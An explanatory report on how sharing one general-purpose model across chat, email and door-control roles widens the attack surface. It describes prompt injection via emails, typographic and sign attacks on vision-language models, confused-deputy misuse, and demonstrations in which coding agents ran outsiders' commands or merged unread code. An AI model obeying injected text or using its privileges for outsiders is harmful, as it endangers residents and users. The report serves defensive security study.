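# Security risks of using one general-purpose model for several application roles

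## What it means for one model to fill several roles

A general-purpose model is a generative model trained on broad data that performs many tasks according to the instructions it receives. ChatGPT runs on such models, as does a growing share of ordinary software. Developers often give one model several jobs in the same application. For example, it may handle customer chat, summaries and translation while also producing outputs that determine whether a payment goes through or a door opens. This arrangement is cheap and usually works, but it creates security risks. Text from a harmless job can reach a dangerous one, someone who tricks the chat function can gain the authority to spend money, and a single fault can affect every job at once.

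Using one model for several roles is a recent practice. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) introduced the term "foundation model" for any model trained on broad data that developers can adapt to a wide range of tasks. It dates the turning point to around 2019, when the language model BERT became the normal starting point for language software instead of one research topic among several. GPT-3, from 2020, did not need retraining for each new task. A plain description of the task in its input was enough for passable results on many tasks that nobody had explicitly trained it to do.

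### The building assistant

A role is one job that an application gives a model, with its own inputs, expected outputs and permissions. For example, a property manager might install an assistant in a block of flats and connect it to one general-purpose model that fills three roles.

| Role | Who supplies the input | What the output controls | What an error costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering tenants' questions | Tenants, by chat; the manager, through the house handbook | Text on a tenant's screen | Usually a missed bin collection; at worst, a neighbour's private details |
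| Summarising maintenance emails | Contractors, and anyone else who knows the address | A digest for the manager | A repair that nobody books |
| Deciding whether to unlock doors | The person at the door; the manager, through the list of residents and expected visitors | The lock | A stranger inside, or a resident stuck outside |

The role that reads the maintenance inbox receives the least trusted text, because anyone can write to that inbox. This role's output is the least consequential, and a different role produces the only output that moves a physical object.

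Real products come close to this. Google's Gemini app lets people control lights, thermostats and locks at home, and *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes attacks in which outside text set off devices in a user's apartment. The worry is older than the product. In August 2023 David C, in *Exercise caution when building off LLMs*, asked readers to imagine a bank assistant that answers account holders' questions and also carries out instructions about their money. (David C is a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre; an LLM is a large language model, the commonest sort of general-purpose model.)

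A door involves both safety and security. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, uses "safety" to mean physical safety, or freedom from conditions that can injure people or damage property. Security means preserving the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and systems, so that outsiders cannot read the data, nobody can improperly change it, and the system works when people need it. The guidance is for operators of critical infrastructure, but the definition of operational technology it adopts includes building management systems and physical access control, so a lock on a block of flats is the kind of object this definition covers.

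Suppose the assistant opens the street door to someone who falsely claims to be the lift engineer. This is an integrity failure, because a forged claim changed the outcome, and it is also a safety failure if the visitor attacks a resident. If the model's supplier has an outage while a paramedic waits outside, availability fails and the harm is still physical, even though nobody attacked the system. If the assistant refuses a visitor by saying that the resident of flat 12 is away until Sunday, it breaches confidentiality even though the door stays shut. Keeping the door locked when in doubt therefore carries risks too.

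A safety-relevant decision is a model output that determines whether people, property, data or money face harm. This definition is broader than the agencies' sense of safety, and such decisions can occur in more than one row of the table. For example, a summary that omits a contractor's remark about a smell of gas is a safety failure. The door lock is a clearer case, and *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) finds that the safety impact rises sharply once a model's language output controls physical actions. CISA and its partners observe that industrial operators typically keep LLMs in the business layers of a network and use narrower predictive models near the machinery. The building assistant lacks this separation because the same model reads the post and operates the lock.

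### How a model takes on a role

An application's developer describes the model's role in text, because a general-purpose model has no role, such as gatekeeper, built in. That text becomes part of the context, which is all the text, images and other data the model receives for one response.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, sets out a common input format. The input is a list of messages, each labeled with its source, which may be OpenAI, the developer, the user, the model (for its earlier replies) or a tool (a program the model can call). OpenAI calls this label a "role", but in this report a role is a job in an application. For the building assistant, a developer message would set out the house rules and list the tools, including a mailbox reader and an unlock command. A tenant's question arrives as a user message. If the model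 generates a call to the mailbox reader, the application runs that program and appends the emails as a tool message, and the model runs again on the longer list. Before each run, software converts the messages into tokens, which are units such as words or pieces of words. The house rules, the tenant's question and a plumber's email all reach the model as tokens, and the response depends on all of them.

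*What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, a 2026 evaluation of language models as device controllers, reproduces a short real prompt. It opens with the model's job, which is to be a helpful assistant that controls the devices in a house. The state of the home follows, room by room, down to a bedroom light at brightness 65 on a scale of 0 to 100. The prompt also gives the available control methods and the required output format, and it ends with the resident's request. Its limits on the model are written instructions, such as to use only the methods provided and to return an error code for a device that does not exist. Unless the surrounding program also checks the output, those limits hold only as well as the model follows instructions.

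OpenAI trains its models to put OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's above the user's, when they conflict. Tool output and quoted text have no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants it. If a model reads an email that says "unlock the side gate", it should therefore treat those words as information, not an instruction. But this ranking is a trained tendency, and OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec, the document that sets out the ranking.

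In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places text in a model's input so that the model treats it as an instruction, even though the application never gave it. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, describes a recruitment tool that scores CVs and a candidate who hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it for interview. This is possible because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data.

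A steering input is any input that changes a decision through something the decision should not depend on. Prompt injection is one variety, but an attacker may not need an instruction. For example, the style of a message at the door steers the decision if the visitor gets in because the message imitates the manager's brisk prose, and a clumsier message with the same facts would have failed.

The places where such inputs can enter are part of the system's attack surface. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines this as every point on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. For the building assistant, that includes the chat window, the maintenance inbox and the intercom, as well as the list of residents if an outsider can find a way to edit it.

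An attacker's gain depends on the assistant's privileges, which are its permissions to read data or take actions. The email role needs permission to read one mailbox, and the door role needs permission to use the unlock command. If a contractor without permission to unlock the door sends an email that gets the assistant to unlock it, the assistant has become a confused deputy, which is a component induced to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them.

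### Three degrees of sharing

"The same model" can describe quite different arrangements, and they differ in what the roles have in common.

**Shared context.** All three roles run in one continuing conversation, so they share all their data. Last night's email about the boiler is still part of the input when the model generates this morning's door decision. Information from the residents' list can also leak into a chat reply. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* identifies this kind of leak as the main risk of assistants that retrieve documents, since they may bypass the permissions on a document or mix information between users. The roles tend to share permissions too. If the developer lists the unlock command once for the whole conversation, the command is available while the model is summarising post. A wrong summary also becomes an input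 to whatever comes next, so mistakes persist. OpenAI notes that very long ChatGPT conversations exceed what the model can process, so the software cuts them down, and a user may not know which parts are gone. In the building, the missing part could be a message that a tenant's keys were stolen.

All the roles share the same weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model turns input into output. Each role sends the model separate requests with its own instructions. Ordinary requests do not change the weights, so nothing in the plumber's email reaches the door decision unless the application copies it across. Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code works this way with its subagents, assistants that take on side tasks. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, each subagent has its own context, instructions, tool access and permissions, and the built-in subagent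 for searching code cannot write files. However, a subagent returns a summary to the main conversation, and an injected sentence can reach that conversation if it survives the summary.

Roles that share the same weights can thus have separate permissions, but only if the developer sets them up. If all three roles of the building assistant run under one service account with access to everything, separating their requests adds very little security.

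Roles filled by the same model share its faults, whatever permissions the developer gives each role. If the model reliably mistakes a certain forged letterhead for a real one, it will do so in both the email role and the door role. This is correlated failure, in which two components fail on the same inputs more often than they would if their failures were independent. Two independent components that each fail on 1% of inputs would both fail on 0.01% of them, while two copies of the same model given the same evidence could both fail on nearly 1%. Prompts differ between roles, so the actual figure for any application lies somewhere between these two and can only be found by testing. The roles also share any changes to the model. David C warned in 2023 that suppliers may alter the model behind an interface, which can break prompts that worked the day before. The roles may also share a usage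 limit. Anthropic counts subagents' requests towards the same usage limits as the main conversation, and under a similar arrangement a flood of maintenance email could leave the door role waiting.

**Shared supplier.** The roles use different models from one company or one family, perhaps a small, cheap model for chat and a larger one for the door. Claude Code also does this, running some of its helper agents on Anthropic's smaller Sonnet and Haiku models. The contexts can be separate and the weights differ, but the roles still share the company's service and the customer's account with it. This can make the supplier a single point of failure, a component whose failure disables or compromises everything that depends on it. For example, an expired account could stop the chat and the door together. The models may also share training data or methods, and Bommasani and colleagues argue that models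 built from the same base model inherit its flaws. How far two models from one family make the same mistakes has to be measured, because it can't be inferred from the brand name.

Each closer degree of sharing includes the looser ones. Roles that share a context also share weights and a supplier, so they have all the shared faults of the looser arrangements as well as their own. An application can also mix degrees, for example by handling chat and email in one conversation and the door in a separate request.

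There is little survey evidence on what developers do in practice. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who build agents, meaning software in which a model uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Of the 22 deployed systems with data on the number of models, 41% used one and 59% used several. In interviews, teams gave reasons other than security for using several models: sending easy subtasks to cheaper models, adding speech, using a specialised model for chemistry, or keeping an old version because an upgrade had broken something.

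### Why developers share a model

Much of the appeal of using one model for several roles is that a team has only one model to connect and maintain. Pan and colleagues found that prompts, tests and surrounding code become tied to a particular model's behaviour, so each extra model adds another set to maintain. Fourteen of their 20 case studies used off-the-shelf models with no further training. Teams said that training a model for a task takes substantial effort and must be repeated when the underlying model changes. The price of running a large model was small compared with the salaries of the experts whose time the system saved, so it mattered less than one might expect.

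A general-purpose model is also attractive because it performs well with little or no data about the task. Bommasani and colleagues expected the largest gains in fields where such data are scarce, and a block of flats is an extreme case. The alternative is a task-specific model, trained or restricted to perform one task, such as a classifier that sorts requests at the door. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) gives 10,000 to 100,000 examples as a rule of thumb for adapting a small model to one task, and few property managers have records of 10,000 door requests labelled with the right answers.

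That paper nonetheless argues against the common practice of sending every request to one general-purpose model, on the grounds that most of an agent's requests are narrow and repetitive, and that a model with 7 billion parameters (weights) costs 10 to 30 times less to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. It also acknowledges that a supplier can keep a general-purpose model busy more easily than a specialised one, and that the staff and equipment needed to run one's own model can cancel out the saving. The paper calls the economics highly case-specific, which seems right, since the saving per request hardly matters for a single building with a handful of door requests an hour.

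Developers can also restrict a model's output by using a typed decision model, which returns a choice, score or probability in a fixed format instead of free text. *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) tests a commercial example, which its supplier, TypeSafe AI, markets as a "System One model". At the door, such a model might choose between "unlock", "keep locked" and "call the manager". Developers can also take part of the decision away from models by using a deterministic check, which is ordinary program code that enforces a rule and gives the same result for the same input. For example, a line of code can refuse to unlock the door for anyone who isn't on the list of residents and expected visitors.

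Security has had little to do with the choice so far. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed between April and November 2025 gave quality and correctness higher priority than security, and relied on the design of the whole system for safety, for instance by letting the agent read data but not change anything. A chat or email digest role can work under that restriction, but the door role can't, because it has to open the door.

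## How a model's breadth widens the inputs that can steer it

A general-purpose model in the door role has many abilities that the job doesn't call for. It can read Portuguese, describe a photograph and write a poem on request. One security argument holds that such abilities give attackers extra ways to change the decision:

1. The decision to open a door should depend on a few facts.
2. A general-purpose model also responds to other things, such as other languages, formats, images and instructions.
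3. Attackers can supply some of those things.
4. Therefore more inputs can wrongly change the decision than if a narrower system made it.

The premises mostly hold. The conclusion is harder to establish because it compares general-purpose systems with narrow ones, which have their own weaknesses.

In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers relevant to AI that senses and acts in the physical world, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that each added capability brings new vulnerabilities. In their simplest example, a face-recognition entry system, an attacker can only target what the sensors take in. With a museum guide robot that holds conversations, the attacker can also target its language comprehension, and with a self-driving car, its route planning. The building assistant does the same job as the entry system, but it also holds conversations like the museum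 guide, so an attacker can target its language comprehension too.

### Testing a form and testing free text

Suppose the building has 200 tenants and 20 doors, and the access rules vary by the hour. A form with fields for tenant, door and hour has 200 × 20 × 24 = 96,000 possible entries. A developer can run them all and compare the results with the house rules. This takes about a minute and a half at 1,000 cases a second, or about 27 hours with a language model that needs a second per case.

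If the visitor can instead type a message of 1,000 tokens, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^1,000 = 10^5000 possible sequences. A computer that had tested a billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^27. Most of the sequences are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too numerous to test. The developer can only test a sample, which gives an idea of how often ordinary messages cause errors, but an attacker looks for the messages that the sample missed.

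The count doesn't measure how many of those sequences would wrongly open the door. A simple program could accept a message of any length, look for a flat number and an entry code, and ignore everything else. It would have the same 10^5000 possible inputs, yet a visitor without the code would gain nothing by rewording the message. Conversely, the three-field form is insecure if anyone can type in a tenant's name without proving who they are. A huge input space rules out exhaustive testing, but whether the system is vulnerable depends on how it uses its input. A developer can confirm that the simple program ignores the rest of the message by reading its code, but can't do the same for a large language model by reading its weights.

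Considering only a few facts works well for a tenant coming home from work, but less well for a paramedic, a burst pipe or a tenant who has lost their keys, because the form has no field for these. Handling such cases is a large part of the appeal of a general-purpose model. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) note in *CHAI* that vision-language models, which take both images and text as input, attract robot builders because they may cope with rare situations. Text in the surroundings should sometimes change a decision too. If a notice on the door says that the floor behind it has collapsed, the assistant should take account of it.

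### When words override pictures

A broad model can respond to the wrong thing in its input. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned to match images with text, and it classifies a picture by picking the closest of several candidate descriptions. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, 2021) describes an experiment in which CLIP classified an apple with the word "iPod" stuck to it as an iPod.

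OpenAI calls this a typographic attack and traces it to the model's ability to read. Some units inside CLIP respond to an idea in any form. One responds to a photo of a spider, a drawing of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs, and the researchers got CLIP to label a dog a piggy bank by adding dollar signs to its picture. Such an attack needs "no more technology than pen and paper". A classifier that can't read might still misidentify the labelled apple, perhaps because the paper hides part of it, but the word's meaning wouldn't matter.

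Bommasani and colleagues describe the general problem as inconsistencies between modalities, or kinds of input such as images and text. If a model recognises the same idea in two modalities, an attacker may be able to exploit conflicts between them. This matters most when the application needs only one modality. Face recognition needs only images, but a system built on CLIP's features would still be sensitive to text, so someone might evade it by wearing clothes with words printed on them. They also imagine a self-driving car treating the word "green" on a billboard as a green light. Researchers have since run tests much like this.

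### Misleading text in front of vehicles and robots

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, measured how much a handwritten word can reduce a model's accuracy at recognizing an object. They took 1,162 photographs, each showing an object next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. They made a copy of each photograph with the word covered, so that any difference in accuracy came from the word. Across 99 models similar to CLIP, accuracy was 26 percentage points lower on average when the word was visible.

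They then tested systems that join an image reader to a large language model, asking each to choose between the real object and the word on the note. The accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o fell only from 99.5% to 96.8%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 99.3% to 91.1%. LLaVA-Llama3, a small open model, fell from 98.1% to 39.5%, which is worse than guessing.

Burbano and colleagues gave a small robotic vehicle a camera and let a vision-language model choose its driving commands. A second vehicle blocked the way, so the right command was to stop. The researchers had optimised the wording and appearance of a printed sign on other photographs, and they then placed the sign in the scene.

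| Model | Wrongly proceeds, no sign | Sign on the blocking vehicle | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one case, GPT-4o's written explanation mentioned a possible collision, then cited the sign as a reason to think that moving was safe. In separate tests on driving scenes, signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English also worked. This supports the premise about other languages, and it means a passer-by might not understand the sign misdirecting the car.

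The sticky notes barely affected GPT-4o, but it usually followed the printed signs. The notes were casual, whereas the researchers had tuned the signs. The tasks also differed, as one was naming an object and the other was choosing a driving command. Preparation did matter in the driving scenes, where some plain signs failed and the model correctly stopped for pedestrians. A developer choosing a model for the door could therefore learn little from a good sticky-note score about how well the model would resist a prepared attacker.

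A wrong label can also persist after the misleading text is out of sight. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, simulated a household robot that fetches and delivers objects. They placed a sticker bearing the name of the wanted object on the robot's expected route. In 40 of 59 episodes (67.8%), the robot picked up the wrong thing, usually the sticker itself but three times a knife in front of it. The robot stored its mistaken label in a map of the room, and in several episodes it explored elsewhere before coming back to collect the wrong item.

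The experiment also shows why a stricter threshold may not help. The robot accepted an object if CLIP's similarity score reached 0.28. Genuine targets scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects between 0.17 and 0.25, so the threshold separated them until a sticker scored in the same range as the genuine targets. Raising the threshold to exclude the sticker would have made the robot reject genuine targets too.

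The robot's original software identified objects with a detector called DETIC, and the researchers added CLIP on top. They state that DETIC alone is not susceptible to misleading text, but they inferred this from its design and did not report an attack on the unmodified robot, so the study reports no direct comparison between a broad and a narrow system. The 59 episodes are also a small and favourable selection from 1,199. The researchers used only those in which the robot, without a sticker, completed the task or failed only at the final placement, since an attack can't be blamed for failures that happen anyway.

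### Ignoring text is not a safe default

Making a model ignore all text in a scene would stop that text from misleading it, but the model would also miss useful information. Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026) explain this trade-off in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*. They tested seven vision-language models as agents that edit images or handle household objects, and put two kinds of text in the pictures. Helpful text gave a legitimate reason to change the plan, such as a notice that a microwave was out of use. Misleading text pushed the agent towards something the user didn't want. The researchers counted the text as successful if the agent's plan was closer to what the text called for than to the user's request.

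Most of the models could read the text easily, but many ignored it. GPT-5 followed none of the misleading text and only 3.7% of the helpful text. An agent that behaves this way would resist a forged sign at the door, but it would also ignore a real warning about wet paint and lead a tenant into it.

The researchers tried adding a separate model that extracts any instructions from the scene and then another that judges whether the agent should follow them. Each cell below gives the percentage of misleading text the agent followed, then the percentage of helpful text it followed.

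| Model | Agent alone | With an extra reader | With a reader and a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0 / 65.0 | 2.4 / 70.7 | 0.7 / 99.0 |
| GPT-5 | 0.0 / 3.7 | 3.5 / 21.3 | 0.0 / 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5 / 45.3 | 36.0 / 52.0 | 0.7 / 100.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5 / 9.3 | 29.1 / 28.3 | 3.3 / 98.0 |

The middle column is the best evidence here that better perception can make a system easier to steer. When a reader pointed out the text, Gemini followed misleading instructions more than six times as often. GPT-4o followed them less often, so the effect isn't universal. Adding the judge cut the rate of following misleading text to about 3% or less for all seven models. The larger gain was in following helpful text, although one small model, DeepSeek-VL, still followed only 38% of it.

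The commercial models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and later ones may do better or worse. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) still describes substantial variation between vision-language models, and tests how lettering size, blur and rotation affect an attack. Developers therefore can't assume that a new model either resists these attacks or is vulnerable to them.

The inputs an attacker can supply also depend on the application. Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can't touch the vehicle or its software but can put a sign in front of its camera. If the assistant has a camera, a visitor at the street door is in the same position and can hold up a sheet of paper or wear a badge that reads "lift engineer". Without a camera, the visitor can't show the assistant anything but can still talk to the intercom.

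### Narrow models can have hidden abilities too

Nobody can list everything a general-purpose model can do, which is part of the case against such models. Bommasani and colleagues discuss this as function creep, the use of a system beyond the purposes its makers foresaw. While learning to match pictures with text, CLIP also learned to represent faces in detail. OpenAI's documentation rules out using it for surveillance, but someone who ignores the documentation could still use it that way. *Foundation models in brief* (2022) likewise argues that generality makes unforeseen uses more likely. In the block of flats, a manager who installed a camera to check for delivery uniforms might later use the same model to record who visits flat 9.

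Function creep concerns what people do with a model, so it isn't an attack on the door decision. It shows that a model has learned more than the application requires, but this is also true of models trained for a single task.

Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, call it "overlearning" when a model learns to recognise things outside its training objective. They trained a small network to classify faces as male or female. Using only the numbers in the network's last internal layer before the answer, a second model could infer a person's race with 62% accuracy, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common group. This held even when every face in the training set was of the same race. In another test, a gender classifier's internal features could be used to identify which of 500 people was in a photograph 34% of the time, compared with about 1%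 by guessing.

They also tried to remove the unwanted information during training, but some of it remained or the model became worse at its proper task, and often both happened. A developer therefore can't assume that a model trained for a narrow task has learned only what the task needs. Still, finding information about race inside a network doesn't prove that race affects its answer. Showing that race is a steering input would require varying it and seeing the output change.

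Adversarial reprogramming makes a narrow model perform an entirely different task without changing its weights. In *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*, Elsayed, Goodfellow and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) took six image classifiers that sort pictures into 1,000 categories and made them count squares. They placed a small picture of some squares inside a specially computed frame and gave the resulting image to each classifier. They had assigned each count an arbitrary category, so the answer "ostrich" could mean ten squares. The classifiers counted correctly between 97.6% and 99.99% of the time, and with other frames they read handwritten digits with at least 95% accuracy.

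*Adversarial Reprogramming Revisited* (2022) writes the idea compactly. If F is the original task and G is the attacker's task, the attacker looks for an input conversion h_in and an output conversion h_out such that

G ≈ h_out ∘ F ∘ h_in.

The method is to convert the new problem into an input that the old model accepts, run the model, and translate its answer. The two tasks can be unrelated, and other researchers have used image classifiers to sort DNA sequences this way.

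A model can be too simple to reprogram this way. Suppose its output is a weighted sum, a·x + b·θ, where x is the small picture and θ is the frame. Changing the frame shifts every output by the same amount, so it can't change how the model processes the picture. Reprogramming requires the frame and the picture to interact, as they do in a neural network with many layers.

Elsayed and colleagues had access to the classifiers' parameters and used them to compute the frames. An attacker can try to redirect a general-purpose model to another task by prompt injection, which takes only a sentence of plain text.

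### What an attacker needs in each case

Narrow systems are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker designs to cause an error. One well-known pattern, printed and placed in view of a camera, makes many image classifiers report a toaster. Li and colleagues list 29 adversarial attacks on visual perception, of which 28 target systems with a specific job, such as detecting or tracking objects, and one targets CLIP. The counts don't show how much more vulnerable narrow systems are, because the list goes back to 2017 and CLIP only appeared in 2021. But the attacks do show that a camera system isn't safe just because it is task-specific.

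Twenty of the 29 attacks assume full access to the model, which an outsider is unlikely to have. Attacks that make invisible changes to an image also tend to work poorly on models they weren't made for. When Chang and colleagues computed such changes against one model, Qwen, they succeeded in up to 94% of misleading cases. The same approach reached at most 14% on InternVL and about 1% on GPT-4o. But the sticky notes used by Westerhoff and colleagues, which weren't written for any particular model, reduced the accuracy of almost every model tested.

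A model's ability to read can save an attacker a good deal of technical work. Burbano and colleagues say that sign-based attacks like theirs are impossible against simpler perception networks, but they did not test one. Their claim follows if a network can't interpret language, although such a network may still fail on a sign for other reasons.

An attacker saves less effort against a model that ignores casual notes, as GPT-4o did, because the attacker has to search for wording that works. But commercial general-purpose models make that search easier. Burbano and colleagues assume that an attacker can send trial images to the same model through its supplier's public interface, which anyone with an account could do from home. A classifier trained for one building would be harder to practise on if its owner kept it private.

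### Do size, long inputs and mixed data make models more vulnerable?

*A case for specialisation in non-human entities* (El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine, 2025) argues that larger models are more vulnerable because they have more parameters, accept longer inputs and learn from more varied data. The paper supports these claims with earlier research and intuitive explanations, not with theorems or experiments of its own, so they depend on how sound that research is and how well it applies to the case at hand.

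Having more parameters can make a model harder to protect against privacy leaks and data poisoning, the planting of malicious examples in its training data. The best-known privacy method adds random noise to every parameter during training to hide the influence of individual records, so a model with more parameters needs more noise overall. The usual defence against poisoning discards training contributions that look unusual. This becomes harder as the number of parameters grows, because honest contributions end up far apart. If they vary by about σ in each of d parameters, their typical distance from the average is roughly σ√d, or 1,000σ for a million parameters. If the defence checks only that distance, an attacker can concentrate the whole 1,000σ in one harmful direction and still pass for an honest contributor.

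This is a sound reason to worry about training, but it has little bearing on what a stranger at the intercom can do. Poisoning matters at the door if an attacker uses it to plant a weakness and later exploits that weakness with a particular image or phrase. Bommasani and colleagues cite an attack on CLIP-style models that required changing as few as two of three million training examples.

The claim about long inputs is more relevant to the door. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that a longer context gives an attacker more room to adapt the model's behaviour, and they cite research on jailbreaking (getting a model to break its own rules). The number of possible inputs grows from 10^5000 for 1,000 tokens to 10^500,000 for 100,000 tokens. This growth alone doesn't prove that a model is vulnerable, but it is a reason to limit the length of door requests. The limit would be a simple precaution,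 since few visitors need 1,000 words to explain why they have come.

The paper argues that a model with many uses needs many kinds of training data, some of it from dubious parts of the web, and that malicious or sensitive items are harder to spot in such a mixture. It also cites several theoretical links between varied data and vulnerability. Westerhoff and colleagues found that the choice of training data affects how well a model resists misleading text. Versions of one image model with the same design but different training data scored between 68% and 92% on the sticky-note photographs. The best version used data chosen for their overlap with a standard list of object categories. Another used data that an earlier CLIP model had helped to select, and it scored only 71%, apparently because it inherited the earlier model's weakness. These results do not isolate the effect of variety in the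 data.

Larger models may be easier to poison, but they may also be harder to fool with a sticky note. Among the 99 CLIP-like models, size had no noticeable relationship with the loss of accuracy. Among systems with a full language model attached, larger ones generally did better. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA lost 41 points and the 34-billion version lost 14, although a 90-billion-parameter Llama model lost 28. *Foundation models in brief* also reports that robustness tends to increase with model and dataset size, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which resisting adversarial examples required extra capacity.

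Another difficulty with using these claims against generality is how El-Mhamdi and colleagues define it. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform many tasks, so a model with a trillion parameters counts as specialised if users can reach it only through an interface for one task. The building's developer could put a very large model behind the three-field form and have a specialised system. The definition suits the third premise, because the interface determines what attackers can supply. But it also means that a specialised system can have the other two features that are supposed to make large models vulnerable, which are their many parameters and their mixed training data.

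The paper also presents a statistical argument in favour of generality, known as Stein's paradox. When estimating three or more unrelated quantities, θ₁ to θₖ, from noisy measurements, a method that combines all the measurements can achieve a lower expected total error, Σ(θ̂ᵢ − θᵢ)², than estimating each quantity from its own measurement, whatever the true values are. El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that combining data takes more computation and assumes that all of it is safe to learn from, which fails if someone has poisoned part of it. The guarantee also covers only the total error, so individual estimates can get worse. A model could improve on average across chat, email and door access decisions while becoming less accurate about door access.

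### What broad training does for robustness

Broad training clearly helps with inputs that are unusual but not hostile. Bommasani and colleagues compare CLIP with ResNet-50, a conventional image classifier. Both were right 76% of the time on a standard set of photographs, but CLIP was 35 percentage points more accurate on sketches of the same kinds of object. This matters for a door camera, which has to deal with rain, glare and residents in fancy dress. However, CLIP did poorly on satellite images, and as of 2021 large models showed little improvement against worst-case attacks, where someone searches for the most damaging change to an input.

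CLIP's ability to recognise sketches and its tendency to be misled by written labels seem to have a common source. A unit that responds to the idea of a spider in any form helps the model recognise a drawing of one, but also makes it respond to the word "spider". OpenAI calls this a possible "double-edged sword". If the two do share a source, a developer can't expect to stop labels from misleading the model without also affecting how it recognises sketches.

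Broad knowledge may also help a model to recognise deception. If the relevant facts are in its context, a general-purpose model might detect that someone claiming to be a lift engineer has arrived at a building without a lift, which a face matcher could not do. The judging step that Chang and colleagues added shows that models can often separate helpful text from misleading text when that is their only task.

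To test the conclusion of the breadth argument, researchers would need to have a general-purpose model and a task-specific one make the same door decisions while attackers with the same access, time and skill tried to change them. Researchers have compared general and specialised agents that operate computers, but none of the experiments with signs and stickers makes this comparison for a physical decision. Those experiments establish that a model's ability to read text gives attackers an additional channel, and that the channel's strength varies greatly from model to model. They don't establish whether closing it would reduce the total number of successful attacks or whether a determined attacker would use the toaster pattern instead.

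## What an injected instruction can reach, and how to separate privileges

An instruction hidden in a maintenance email can at most spoil a summary if the model reading the email has no access to the street door's lock. But if the application also gives the model the unlock command in the same request, the instruction can cause the model to unlock the door.

### The confused deputy

This kind of misuse is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers in the 1970s. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a program, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so it could store statistics there, but that directory also held the billing records. When one customer named the billing file as the place for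 the debugging output, the operating system let the compiler overwrite the bills because it had permission to write to that file.

Hardy traced the accident to the compiler's two sources of authority. It wrote statistics on its own authority and debugging output on the customer's, but it could not specify to the operating system which one applied. In a confused deputy attack, someone who lacks a permission supplies input that determines how a component with that permission uses it, and the system checks only the component's permission. A lock that opens because of an ordinary bug, without an outsider directing it, is not a confused deputy.

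Hardy's solution was a capability, a token that both identifies a thing and gives permission to use it. A customer would hand the compiler a capability for the output file, and a customer without access to the billing file couldn't hand over a capability for it. Checking file names wouldn't have solved the problem, because the compiler would have needed an up-to-date list of every sensitive file. With capabilities, the assistant in the building could pass a tenant's own digital key to the lock instead of using a master key.

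Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capabilities don't stop every confused deputy attack, because an attacker may be able to influence the deputy without naming a resource. For example, if a program holds its own key and opens a door whenever a message contains the word "engineer", the sender needs neither a key nor the name of the door. Rajani and colleagues also showed that a system can prevent these attacks by tracking where the information behind each action came from. Language models are especially vulnerable to this kind of influence because any word in the context can affect the output.

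### From a maintenance email to an open door

Suppose a stranger emails the maintenance address a routine-looking note about the lift and includes a line instructing the assistant to unlock the street door. The manager has asked the assistant only for a summary of the day's emails. The door opens if all five of these steps occur.

| Step | Design choice that makes it possible | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
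| The email reaches the assistant | The inbox accepts mail from anyone | Accept only known contractors |
| Its full text enters the model's context | The application passes on raw text | Pass on a few selected facts |
| The unlock command is available during the summary | The developer listed every tool once, for all roles | Offer only the mailbox reader |
| The model generates an unlock command | The model chooses actions after reading the email | Fix the actions beforehand |
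| The application sends the command to the lock | All roles use one account, and no program checks who asked | Check each command against the manager's rules |

Breaking any one step would stop this attack, but some fixes work better than others. Accepting only known contractors shuts out new ones, and an attacker might take over a known contractor's mailbox. Withholding the unlock command during summaries has almost no drawbacks, because a summary never requires it.

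Researchers have caused similar failures in products that people use. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the programming assistants Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Gemini CLI from Google. In one demonstration, an outsider's comment on a software problem appeared to come from the project's maintainer, and the assistants tried to run the harmful command it contained. In another, an outsider proposed a malicious code change with a description that made it look as if the assistant had already inspected the code, and the assistant merged the code without reading it.

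The outsiders had permission to post text, but not to run commands on the user's computer or change the project. The assistants had those permissions and used them on the outsiders' behalf. All three products asked the user for approval first, but the explanation they displayed repeated the false information. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI acknowledged the researchers' reports. Both these attacks and the ones on Google's Gemini app that set off devices in a user's apartment were demonstrations, not crimes.

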